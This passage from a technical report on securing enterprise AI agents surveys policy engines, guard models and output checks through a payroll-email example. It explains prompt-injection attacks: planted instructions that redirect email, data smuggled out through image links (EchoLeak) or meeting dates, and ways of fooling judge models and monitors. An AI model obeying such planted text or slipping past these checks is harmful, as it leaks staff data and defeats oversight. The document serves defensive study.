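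The "verify_with_ai" function sends another model a narrow question about selected text. For Dana's email, that model receives only the totals and the draft. Planted text might still cause a wrong answer, but a wrong "yes" can't change the recipient or allow a second email.

Some requests can't be planned in advance. If Dana asked the assistant to answer the questions in the auditor's letter, the policy would at first allow it only to read the letter, with the rest of the policy marked "defer" to show that it was still unwritten. After the assistant reads the letter, the generator uses the letter's text to write the rest. This relaxes the generator's isolation, but Tiffany and colleagues argue that Dana has delegated the instructions to the letter, as if she had pasted it into her request. That is reasonable only if the letter is genuine and the auditor is entitled to everything requested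 in it. If the letter includes a request for named salaries, the generated part of the policy may allow the assistant to send them, so the company still needs its fixed rule against sending them.

### A test with a fully hijacked agent

Many security tests plant instructions and count how often the agent follows them, so the results mix the policy's effect with the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could make it propose any call. They also assumed that every question to the judge returned "yes" and that a deferred part written from attacker-controlled text allowed everything. They counted an attack as blocked only if no permitted sequence of calls could achieve its goal.

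The researchers settled most cases automatically. An attack counted as failed if the policy forbade a tool it needed, and as successful if the policy allowed a known attack sequence or another model found one that the policy allowed. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

The baseline was a tool allowlist that a model wrote for each task, with no conditions on the tools' arguments. The tests used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks across 32 applications.

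| Measure | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks blocked, of 949 | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon attacks blocked, of 212 | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per Toolathlon task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The AgentDojo ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both defences did worse on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools and data that the task needs. The allowlist was a weaker baseline than Conseca, whose policies restrict arguments as well as tools, so the results don't show how much Sapien improves on the earlier system.

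Most of the attacks that Sapien failed to block depended on the meaning of text (82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon). In Dana's case, the assistant could send the right auditor an email with false totals. Sapien would rely on the judge to detect them, and the test assumes that an attacker can fool the judge. Another 16.1% on AgentDojo succeeded because Sapien often lets agents read freely to find information. For example, one attack only had to get the agent to visit a chosen web page. The rest, including 16% on Toolathlon, got through because the generator wrote a looser policy than it could have, such as one that fixed the folder for a new file but not its name.

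Sapien had little effect on task success. Depending on the model, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. On Toolathlon, the success rate was within 4% of the rate without a policy. Failures often occurred because the generator had no access to the data the agent would find. In one case, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database listed "London Luxury".

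On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents made an allowed call after only 31% of refusals, because the engine had usually blocked the change the user wanted and there was no other way to make it.

Most of the extra time goes into writing the policy, which took 148 seconds on average on Toolathlon. The agents recovered some of that time by taking fewer steps, perhaps because the policy gave them an outline of the task. Short tasks don't allow this saving, and an average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without it. Dana's request is also short, so generating the policy might take longer than the work itself.

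### Progent: rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write a policy from the request and revise it as the agent learns more. After each call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result, which could contain planted text. If an update might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes new rules. An SMT solver then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they do, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect automatically.

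For example, once the assistant has looked up the auditor's address, Progent could narrow a rule that allows email to any audit firm to that one address. If planted text led the model to propose adding another address, the solver would detect the wider access. This protects Dana only if the first policy is narrow, because a policy that already allowed email to any address would let the assistant write to the planted one without a rule change.

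On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every policy update was approved in the test. The share was 2.5% with the first policy alone, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed expansion of access. Only 6% of updates expanded access, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

Progent did worse when a rival project, *Trident* (2026), tested it on ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks in which the agent usually has to read untrusted text to find out what to do. When the testers approved every rule update, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model. The text the agent needed also contained the attack, so the model proposed rules that permitted both the task and the attack. In such tasks, Progent's safety depends heavily on the approver, and people tend to approve requests too readily.

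### ActGov: rules frozen before deployment

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to write rules, but finishes before the agent goes into service. The model drafts rules from tool descriptions, records of ordinary tasks and examples of successful attacks. A solver searches for cases in which the rules would break a stated safety requirement, and the model revises the rules until no such cases remain. Administrators then review the rules, and the system freezes them.

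The finished rules have three layers. Task permissions link a request to the tools and resources it needs, hard invariants apply to every task, and procedural obligations set conditions for uncertain cases, such as a recipient whose identity is unclear. During a session, code makes the decisions, but it relies on a model for some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, so a model error can lead to a wrong decision.

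The researchers used half of the attack cases in each benchmark to develop the rules and the other half to test them. On AgentDyn, whose tasks often depend on instructions from third parties, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded under ActGov. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60.0% of the attack-free tasks under ActGov, 21.7% under Progent and 76.7% without a defence. On AgentDojo, ActGov stopped every attack, but the same model completed more tasks under Progent (81.6%) than under ActGov (75.5%).

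ActGov's rules worked poorly in new settings. When the researchers applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the share of completed tasks fell from 60.0% to 10.0%. Rules that are tested and frozen in advance suit a payroll assistant whose work changes little from quarter to quarter. A company that keeps adding tools would often have to test and freeze its rules again.

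### A commercial version that skips the generated code

UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google Cloud's agent platform now uses Tsai and Bagdasarian's approach. But according to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, administrators write the product's rules in plain English, and the product doesn't turn them into code. Instead, a model compares each proposed call with the rules, the user's request and the chat history.

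This is easier to set up, but every decision then depends on a classifier. If the chat history contains planted text, the classifier may read it too. One of Google's sample rules limits refunds to $80, which a line of Cedar could enforce exactly. Google presents the product as an addition to ordinary access controls, and a company should use it that way.

### Fixed rules, generated rules or both

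People can read fixed rules before they take effect, compare versions with a solver and replay old sessions against them. A generated policy may apply for only a few minutes, usually without anyone reading it, and the same request may produce a different policy the next day. The company would have to store each policy with the log to explain later why an email was sent. Fixed rules also restrict the user, whereas a generated policy follows the user's wishes and so offers no protection if Dana asks for something she shouldn't have.

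Generated rules are useful because a company can't foresee every request. Its fixed rules have to allow everything payroll analysts do in a year, including emailing suppliers, but this request needs only one email to one address.

The company can combine generated and fixed rules by allowing a call only if both sets allow it. The table applies this to Dana's session, where the fixed rules let payroll staff email outside contacts but forbid sending them salary figures with names attached.

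| Proposed call | Fixed rules | Generated rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals to the auditor | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Totals to a supplier, after a planted instruction | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Named salaries to the auditor, at Dana's request | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Named salaries to the planted address | Deny | Deny | Deny |

If the gateway requires an Allow from both the fixed rules and the generated ones, a mistake in the generated rules can block legitimate work but can't permit anything the fixed rules forbid. The company therefore doesn't have to prove that the generated rules are narrower than the fixed ones. But the engine must evaluate the two sets separately, because a generated permit rule added to the company's own Cedar rules could extend access.

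Other designs differ in how strictly they follow this principle. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), only the data owner's policy can make a call eligible, and a policy for a particular agent can only narrow that permission. Progent also supports fixed "generic policies", whose prohibitions generated rules can't override. But generated rules can permit calls that the fixed policies don't cover, and they can't restrict calls that the fixed policies explicitly allow. A company that wants generated rules only to narrow access would have to change this.

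*Trident* describes the most fully developed combination. An administrator writes a root policy for all tasks. For each request, an isolated model writes a starting policy and a ceiling that limits the whole task. A solver confirms that the starting policy lies within the ceiling and the ceiling within the root policy. The administrator also writes templates with blanks, such as "one payment of at most $5,000 to this account". During the task, ordinary software fills in the account from the company's vendor records, never from an email. A person can approve a single call beyond the ceiling, but not one beyond the root policy.

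On ReplanInject, agents using Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 33.9% to 68.7% for Progent. Trident asked the user for approval about once per task. At most 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved every request, and none succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, several times as much as Progent with some models.

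The root policies added little in this test. In a single run with GPT-4.1, the researchers replaced them with generic rules that allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change. The share of tasks completed under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%, and successful attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.8% when the user approved everything. But the user in the benchmark is always honest, so it leaves out requests such as Dana asking to see the board's pay, where a company most needs fixed rules.

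Generated rules add much more for an assistant with hundreds of tools than for one with a few restricted tools. Dana's might have only a query for totals and an email tool that can reach only the auditor, so there would be little left for generated rules to restrict. For a request that recurs every quarter, the company could generate the policy once, have the payroll manager correct and approve it, and reuse it with a new date. This avoids the delay of generating a policy each quarter and ensures that someone has read the rules before they apply.

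## What can be caught in the answer before it is released?

Rules on tool calls can limit who receives an email, but most of them don't cover its wording. The post-processing layer checks the text itself, both for data that the recipient isn't allowed to see and for content that breaks a rule, such as a ban on insults or medical advice. The engine should release a polite, accurate sentence such as "Priya Shah earns £64,000" only to people allowed to see it, whereas an insult is unacceptable whoever receives it.

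### Four checks for disclosure

The cheapest check runs detectors for names, account numbers and other personal data on the answer, as the engine already does on incoming text.

A more precise check compares the answer with the files the assistant retrieved in the session. The engine has a record of those files, so it can split each one into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and search the answer for the same runs. It can search for figures in the same way. If the answer contains "64,000" and the only retrieved file with that number is the salary table, that is good reason to block the answer. Stock phrases cause false positives, but the engine can ignore any run that also appears in the company's public documents.

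The company can also plant a unique, meaningless string such as "zq7-heron-4418" in each Restricted file as a marker. If the marker appears in an answer, the model almost certainly copied part of the file. A summary of the file will usually leave the marker out, so markers mainly catch wholesale copying.

The answer takes the session's context label. In the last check, the engine blocks the answer, whatever its wording, if the recipient may not read data with that label. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that checks the data the assistant queried. A language model wrote code to compare the databases and columns a hospital agent used with those open to the user's role, and the verdicts were right in over 98% of cases.

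| Check | Paraphrase | Translation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors for personal data | Find names and numbers, miss reworded facts | Find most names and numbers | Miss it |
| Matching with the session's files | Finds unchanged figures only | Finds unchanged figures only | Misses it |
| Planted markers | Miss it | Miss it unless the marker survives | Miss it |
| Label compared with recipient's rights | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |

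Inference here means that the recipient works out a fact the answer doesn't state. If an answer mentions that Priya earns exactly as much as the lowest-paid manager, anyone who knows the managers' pay scale can work out her salary. Only the label check doesn't depend on the answer's wording, which is also why it blocks harmless sentences as readily as harmful ones.

### Why a scan can't tell where a statement came from

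Bhatt and colleagues argue that scanning an answer's text can't determine whether a disclosure is allowed, because the text doesn't show where the information came from. If an answer gives a project's revenue as $7 million, the model may have taken the figure from a press release or from a confidential forecast, and the sentence would be identical. Data-loss tools have no record of which document each sentence came from, and they don't account for what the recipient is allowed to read.

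An answer can also leak a fact in a form that no scan would detect. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a planted instruction leads an assistant to propose a meeting on 7 May, and the sender learns from the date that revenue is $7 million.

Matching against the session's files partly addresses the first objection, because it shows which retrieved files contain the figure. It does not catch the meeting date, which matches no text in the forecast. The label check would stop both messages if the model had read the forecast.

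Bhatt and colleagues therefore rely on controlling what enters the context, which seems right when an attacker can influence the wording. But an accidental leak is likely to contain plain names and figures, so a scan is still worth running, as long as the company doesn't treat a clean result as permission to send the answer.

### Links, images and attachments

An answer can also carry data in places the reader doesn't look. The address behind a link can contain extra text, and whoever runs the linked site receives that text when the user clicks. Images are more dangerous because many applications load them automatically. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider's email could make the assistant put company data into an image address, and the user's application sent the data out when it loaded the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported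 no known use of it against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The remedy is for the chat window and the mail program to load no outside images in model-written text and to show web addresses as plain text. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its Q for Business assistant by not displaying links. A list of approved sites gives less protection, because an approved service may itself accept or pass on data, as the attack on Cowork showed.

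Users often need links to sources, though. The model can refer to a source by number, and ordinary software can then insert the link from the company's document catalogue. The model never writes the link's address, so it can't add anything to it.

These limits don't help if the assistant has a tool that opens web pages, because the request comes from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that such a request may not appear in the records of the user's browser or computer. The gateway should therefore treat opening a web page as sending data and check the address as it would an outgoing email.

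Attachments need the same care, because a spreadsheet that displays only totals may still contain the individual records on a hidden sheet or in the data stored behind a summary table. The engine should check the whole file or have software build the attachment from approved data. It should also delete invisible characters, which can carry text that neither Dana nor a reviewer would notice.

### Guard models with fixed categories

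The oldest checks on content are lists of forbidden words, which can fail badly. In 1996, a profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up for AOL because the town's name contains a four-letter profanity (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*).

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text by its meaning. It returns a verdict such as "unsafe", usually with a category such as violent crime. The same guard can check a prompt before the assistant receives it and an answer before the user sees it.

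Meta's first Llama Guard, released in 2023, has seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on about 14,000 examples. Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, has 12 billion parameters. *TRACE* (2026), which compares guard models, does not list any version of Llama Guard as supporting a company's own categories.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tested 15 guards in a single benchmark run. The table gives its results for Nvidia's Nemotron guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and two versions of Llama Guard. Each pair of figures shows the share of harmless texts the guard flagged, then the share of harmful texts it missed.

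| Guard | Prompts | Answers | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 8% / 38% | 1% / 66% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 24% / 16% | 5% / 69% | 86 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 7% / 39% | 0% / 42% | 243 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 4% / 18% | 1% / 33% | 97 ms |

The developers of a competing guard ran this test, so the choice of cases may not favour the other guards. But *RealGuard* (2026) also found that Llama Guard 4 did worse on answers, catching 53% of harmful answers compared with 64% of harmful prompts. A company that has only tested its guard on prompts may therefore overestimate how well the guard checks answers.

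Benchmark scores can also mislead by overstating how much a guard adds to the model's own refusals. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that four guards were more likely to catch requests the protected model would refuse anyway than requests it would answer.

Fixed categories also leave out most of what a company cares about. No general category covers a rule like "the auditor may receive totals but no figures on named people", and retraining a guard for each such rule would be slow.

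### Guards that read a written policy

A newer kind of guard receives the policy along with the text it judges. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 as downloadable models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an administrator only has to edit the policy text. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for it, including the set in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

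The model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which helps an administrator find ambiguous wording in the policy. But the reasoning is a poor record of why the engine blocked an answer. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it may contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

In OpenAI's own test, the guard received several policies at once and had to judge the text correctly under all of them. The larger version did so in 46.3% of cases, and OpenAI's unreleased internal version in 52.2%. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. This kind of safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some product launches.

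*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines where such guards fail. It provides three policies for each of 1,000 conversations, and a guard succeeds only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation broke, about six on average. The table shows the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's success rate when it received the whole policy and when it judged one rule at a time.

| Kind of policy | Average number of rules | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
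|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same structure in invented terms | 33 | 0.2% | 8.0% |

In the one-rule test, the researchers also selected the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, which accounts for some of the improvement. Even so, a company should give a guard one short rule with its exceptions rather than the whole staff handbook, which means running 29 checks for 29 rules. GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, handled whole policies better but still named the exact set in only 35.3% of cases with exceptions. It sometimes treated claims that the chatbot had only reported or denied as the chatbot's own.

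Scores are higher when the guard only has to return yes or no. In *AdaGuard* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an overall F1 score of 90.5%. In a separate project, also called *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested guards on records of agent sessions under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Their four-billion-parameter guard was right in 89.3% of cases, while Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, caught only 27% of the violations. On a test from the developers of DynaGuard, a rival guard, DynaGuard's larger version was right in 80.1% of cases and Feng and colleagues' guard in 71.8%. Each did best on its own developers' test, so a company should test candidates on its own rules and documents before choosing.

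A guard may also give the right verdict without applying the policy. *LPG* (2026) took texts that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and ran the guards again. The correct verdict was now "safe", but DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, apparently because it had learned what usually counts as a violation. A company can easily repeat this test by removing, for example, its rule on salaries. If the guard still blocks salary totals, it isn't applying the policy.

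Two guard models from 2026 are small enough to run on every answer. Shieldstral, with three billion parameters, takes the policy as a yes-or-no question and returns a probability without writing any text, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. To address the weakness that *LPG* exposed, Mistral AI trained it partly on texts rewritten to break one policy but not a very similar one. PolicyLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, scores a text under several categories at once. Ponak and colleagues describe it as fast enough for live chat.

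### Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly tested checks on answers, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, protect against a single danger. They stop Claude models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method, which starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules on what the model may and may not help with. Language models generate examples from those rules, and the classifiers are trained on them.

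The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, whose changes include judging each answer together with the request. This matters for payroll data as well. The answer "Yes, slightly" is harmless by itself, but it discloses Priya's approximate salary if the question was whether she earns more than £60,000.

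The other change is a first stage that takes little compute, in which a probe (a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations) screens every exchange. Only the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5%, go to a separate classifier. Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything. The final decision combines both scores, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

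In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing required. Refusals fell less than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live queries. Testers who adapted to the defences found one serious gap in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. At the older rate they would have found about four, so the result is encouraging but could partly be luck.

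Few companies could build this for their own rules, because it took thousands of hours of testing on one narrow subject and the probe needs access to the model's internals. But a company can copy the two-stage structure by running a small guard on every answer and a larger guard on the answers the small one flags.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose a company's assistants write 1,000,000 answers a year and 0.1% of them leak something. The detector catches 95% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers.

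| | Leaks | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Released | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are real. If a person spent three minutes on each alarm, the review would take about 547 hours a year. The high share of false alarms can also cause approval fatigue.

Catching more leaks barely changes the proportion of alarms that are real, which would be 9.0% with 99% detection. Reducing false positives helps far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless answers, about the share of all queries that Anthropic's system flags, 66% of the alarms would be real.

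The company can also check fewer answers. Suppose all the leaks come from the 20,000 sessions in which the assistant read Restricted data, with one answer per session. If the detector runs only on those, it still catches 950 leaks but flags only 190 harmless answers, so 83% of its alarms are real. The context label already identifies these sessions. Narrowing the check this way is a better use of effort than buying a slightly more accurate detector, though leaks from mislabeled data would go unchecked.

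### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chat assistants usually display text as the model produces it, which conflicts with checking the answer before release. The engine can handle this in three ways.

| Method | What the user experiences | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | A wait until the model has finished | Users may find the assistant slow |
| Buffer a passage at a time | Text appears slightly late | The first part of a disclosure may appear before the rest makes it recognisable |
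| Display at once and retract | No delay | The user may already have read or copied the text |

Qwen (2025) presents Qwen3Guard as a guard that can check text as it arrives. Cunningham and colleagues' system also scores an answer as the model writes it, and blocks everything after the first flag. Scoring partial answers makes training harder, because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and the opening of a harmful answer may be harmless. The researchers therefore trained their probe mainly on the passages it scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

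Retraction suits cases where a few seconds of exposure do little damage. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning check in parallel with the answer and steps in if it finds a problem. That can limit how much of an offensive reply a user reads, but it can't undo the disclosure if Sam has already read his manager's salary.

The engine can choose the method by context label. It could display answers based on Public data immediately, buffer those based on Internal data and hold any that draw on Confidential or Restricted files. When it buffers, each check should cover the whole answer so far, not just the newest passage, because a name in one paragraph and a salary in the next are harmless separately but not together. The engine should always hold email, which never needs to stream.

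### Repair or refusal

Blocking an answer that fails a check is the safest response but often the least useful. If a two-page summary contains one forbidden name, the rest may be exactly what the user needs.

Software can delete the offending words from an answer, but a reader may be able to work them out from what remains. If a table shows two pay rises of £2,000 and £3,500, a blank for the third and a total of £9,000, the reader can calculate that the missing rise is £3,500. The engine therefore has to remove the total or a second row as well, and the reader may then misunderstand what is left.

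Sending the draft back to the model for a rewrite, along with the rule it broke, usually gives a more readable result. The engine has to run every check again on the new draft, because the model still has the salary records in its context and may include a different name. After two failed drafts, the engine should block the answer or refer it to a person.

It is safer, though slower, to write the new draft in a fresh session that contains only the approved data.

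A refusal can disclose information. "I can't discuss the planned redundancies in Leeds" confirms that somebody is planning them. Copilot's reply about Project Bunny had the same weakness, because it acknowledged an internal reference while withholding its content. The engine should give the same reply, such as "I have no information I can share on that", whether or not a forbidden file exists.

If the engine refuses only when the true answer is sensitive, a refusal reveals the answer even when its wording is consistent. Suppose employees ask whether a colleague is on a redundancy list. If the assistant replies "no" for people who aren't on it and refuses for those who are, every refusal means "yes". The decision to refuse must depend on the subject of the question and the rights of the person asking, not on the answer. Unlike a check on finished text, a check before retrieval naturally works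 this way, so the company should forbid such subjects at the start of the session.

Detailed reasons are still useful to the people who maintain the rules. The engine can log which rule fired and on which words, and give the user only the general message. The log then contains the sensitive text, so it needs the same label as that text.

### Dana's summary

The auditor's email must contain totals and nothing about a named person. The earlier Cedar rules relied on a fact called "namesPeople", and the text checks must supply its value.

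The company can make the job easier by not letting the model write any figures. The model writes sentences with placeholders, and ordinary software fills them in from the approved table of totals:

```
Engineering salaries rose by {rise_percent} in {quarter},
to a total of {total_salaries} for {headcount} people.
```

The engine rejects any draft with a number outside a placeholder, whether in digits or in words. This deterministic check permits known figures instead of searching for forbidden ones, so it catches a paraphrased salary as well as an exact one. It also prevents false totals, provided the model puts each placeholder in the right sentence.

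The remaining risk is that the draft's wording could identify an employee. The engine compares the draft with the staff directory, including first names, initials and employee numbers, and with the company's list of identifying details. The table shows how the engine would treat some example sentences.

| Sentence in the draft | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Salaries rose by {rise_percent} in {quarter}." | Pass | The software inserts approved figures |
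| "Priya Shah received the largest rise." | Fail | The name is in the staff directory |
| "The largest rise went to the database specialist in Leeds." | Fail | Job title and office together identify one person |
| "The three people in the platform team earn a combined £212,000." | Fail | The figures are not in placeholders, and the group is too small |
| "Most of the increase reflects the new arrival from a competitor." | Uncertain | No listed detail, but colleagues would know who it is |

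The last sentence needs a judgement about meaning. The engine can ask a guard that reads policies one narrow question: "Could someone who knows this company work out from this email how one person's pay changed?" The guard should receive only the draft, so nothing in the retrieved files can influence it.

If any check fails, the engine sets "namesPeople" to true and the named-figures rule blocks the email. If all checks pass, the engine sets the fact to false. If a check crashes or times out, the engine leaves the fact unset, and the corrected auditor rule blocks the email.

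False positives from the guard matter much less here than they would across a million routine answers. The company sends this email four times a year, so even a guard that flagged a fifth of harmless drafts would cause less than one unnecessary review a year on average. The company can therefore set the guard's threshold very strictly.

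## How do the layers work together, what do they cost, and how are they tested?

Dana's email to the auditor goes through checks in all three layers before it leaves the company. Each check misses some violations, so their combined protection depends on whether they miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose three checks examine the same email and any one of them can block it. On their own, they miss 10%, 20% and 30% of violations and wrongly block 1%, 2% and 2% of harmless emails. If their errors are independent, a miss by one check makes a miss by another no more likely, and the combined rates are:

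```
Violations missed:        0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30      = 0.006, or 0.6%
Harmless emails blocked:  1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98  = 0.049, or 4.9%
```

At the other extreme, the checks fail on the same cases. Every violation that the best check misses also gets past the other two, so the combined miss rate is 10%. Out of 1,000 violations, 100 get through instead of 6, and the two weaker checks add only false positives. This is why the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recommends layers of defence that are independent as well as overlapping. Engineers call this layered approach the Swiss cheese model, after a stack of slices whose holes rarely line up.

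The company can also require two checks to agree before the engine blocks anything. For the two better checks, with independent errors, the choice has these effects:

| When the engine blocks | Violations missed | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either check objects | 2% | 3.0% |
| Both checks object | 28% | 0.02% |

Requiring several checks to agree before blocking may suit a rule about tone, where a mistaken block does more harm than a missed violation. For a rule protecting salary data, a flag from any one check should be enough to block.

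Multiplying miss rates makes sense only if every check could catch the violation. If only the text check can detect a total covering two people, its 30% miss rate is also the system's miss rate for that violation. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems in which each layer guards against a different danger, so a failure in any layer makes the system unsafe. If three such layers each work 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2), however their failures are related. Overlap between failures helps here, because if they all fell in the same sessions, the system would be safe 99% of the time.

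The company should therefore list which checks could catch each kind of violation.

| Violation | Checks that could catch it |
|---|---|
| Named salaries sent to the planted address | Address rule, context label, text checks |
| Named salaries sent to the auditor | Context label, text checks |
| A total that covers only two people | Group-size check on the approved totals |
| An invented total | Placeholders that software fills in |

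The last two rows each depend on a single check, so those checks need the most testing.

### Why checks fail together

Checks that look separate can fail for the same reason. If the assistant, the judge of its tool calls and the guard on its answers all run on the same model, a planted instruction that misleads one may mislead all three. Using different models only partly solves this problem. Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading models share much of their training data and that every layer examines the same plan. Karne found that guards mostly catch requests the model would refuse anyway, which is an example of such overlap.

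A missing label is harder to notice because it affects deterministic checks that seem unrelated. If a salary file has no label and the detectors find nothing, the engine admits the file as ordinary text and the context label stays too low. As a result, the recipients rule allows the email, and the chat window displays the answer without holding it.

The company can make the checks less likely to fail together by giving them different inputs, methods and sources of facts. For the auditor's email, the gateway can compare the address with the contracts register, ordinary code can compare the draft with the staff directory, and a guard can read only the draft. None of these checks depends on the file's label.

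*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies this idea in an open-source agent with up to four tiers of checks on each tool call: fixed rules, then pattern rules alongside a small classifier, then a language model, and finally a person. The language model is meant to be different from the agent's own, and it receives only the proposed action, so the rest of the conversation can't influence it. The action might itself contain an instruction to approve it, so the model must also repeat a given string in its reply, and the system blocks the action if the string is missing. Such an instruction could still succeed if it left the string intact. Without the rest of the conversation, the model also sometimes can't tell whether an ambiguous action fits the task.

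A company can measure how much the checks' misses overlap by running every check on the same set of test violations, including those an earlier check blocked. If three checks miss 10%, 20% and 30% of violations and their errors are independent, about six violations in a set of 1,000 should get past all three. If 40 get past, the checks share a weakness, and the next step is to find out what those 40 cases have in common.

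### What each layer passes on

A later check often needs facts that only an earlier one had. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) measures the effect of withholding them. Its system adds four decisions to a small question-answering model: whether to admit the request, how to handle it, whether the retrieved passages are good enough to use, and whether to release the answer.

In one experiment, every check stayed in place, but the release check no longer received the retrieved passages that it normally compares with the answer. Over 200 cases, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, while the share of blocked answers rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. Most of the additional errors were therefore probably good answers that the system blocked. A layer that lacks information can make the system much less useful without making it safer.

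For Dana's request, the layers need to pass on at least the following.

| Passed on | Later use | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's signed token | Rules on each tool call | The tool acts with the assistant's own rights |
| Labels of everything the model has read | The recipients rule | A salary in a new draft counts as unlabelled text |
| The list of retrieved files | Comparing the answer with its sources | The text check can't recognise copied passages |
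| A warning that a file may contain an instruction | The trusted-context rule | The gateway treats the context as trusted |
| An approval, with the exact text it covers | Sending the email | A changed draft goes out under an old approval |
| The session identifier | Limits on the number of records | Each count starts again at zero |

Ordinary software should keep this record outside the model's context so that planted text can't change it. An earlier "allow" should never prevent a later check from blocking an action. A file that passed the classifier for planted instructions may still contain one, so the gateway has to check the resulting email independently.

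### Tested and untested designs

Several groups have proposed complete layered designs, but few have tested one as a whole. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Shamsujjoha and colleagues, proposes an architecture of layered guardrails for agents. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the paper draws on a systematic literature review and classifies guardrails by the quality they protect, the stage when they act and the object they guard, such as a goal, plan, tool or output. A company can use this classification to look for gaps. Dana's company, for example, guards tools and outputs closely but has no check on the assistant's plan unless it generates rules for each task.

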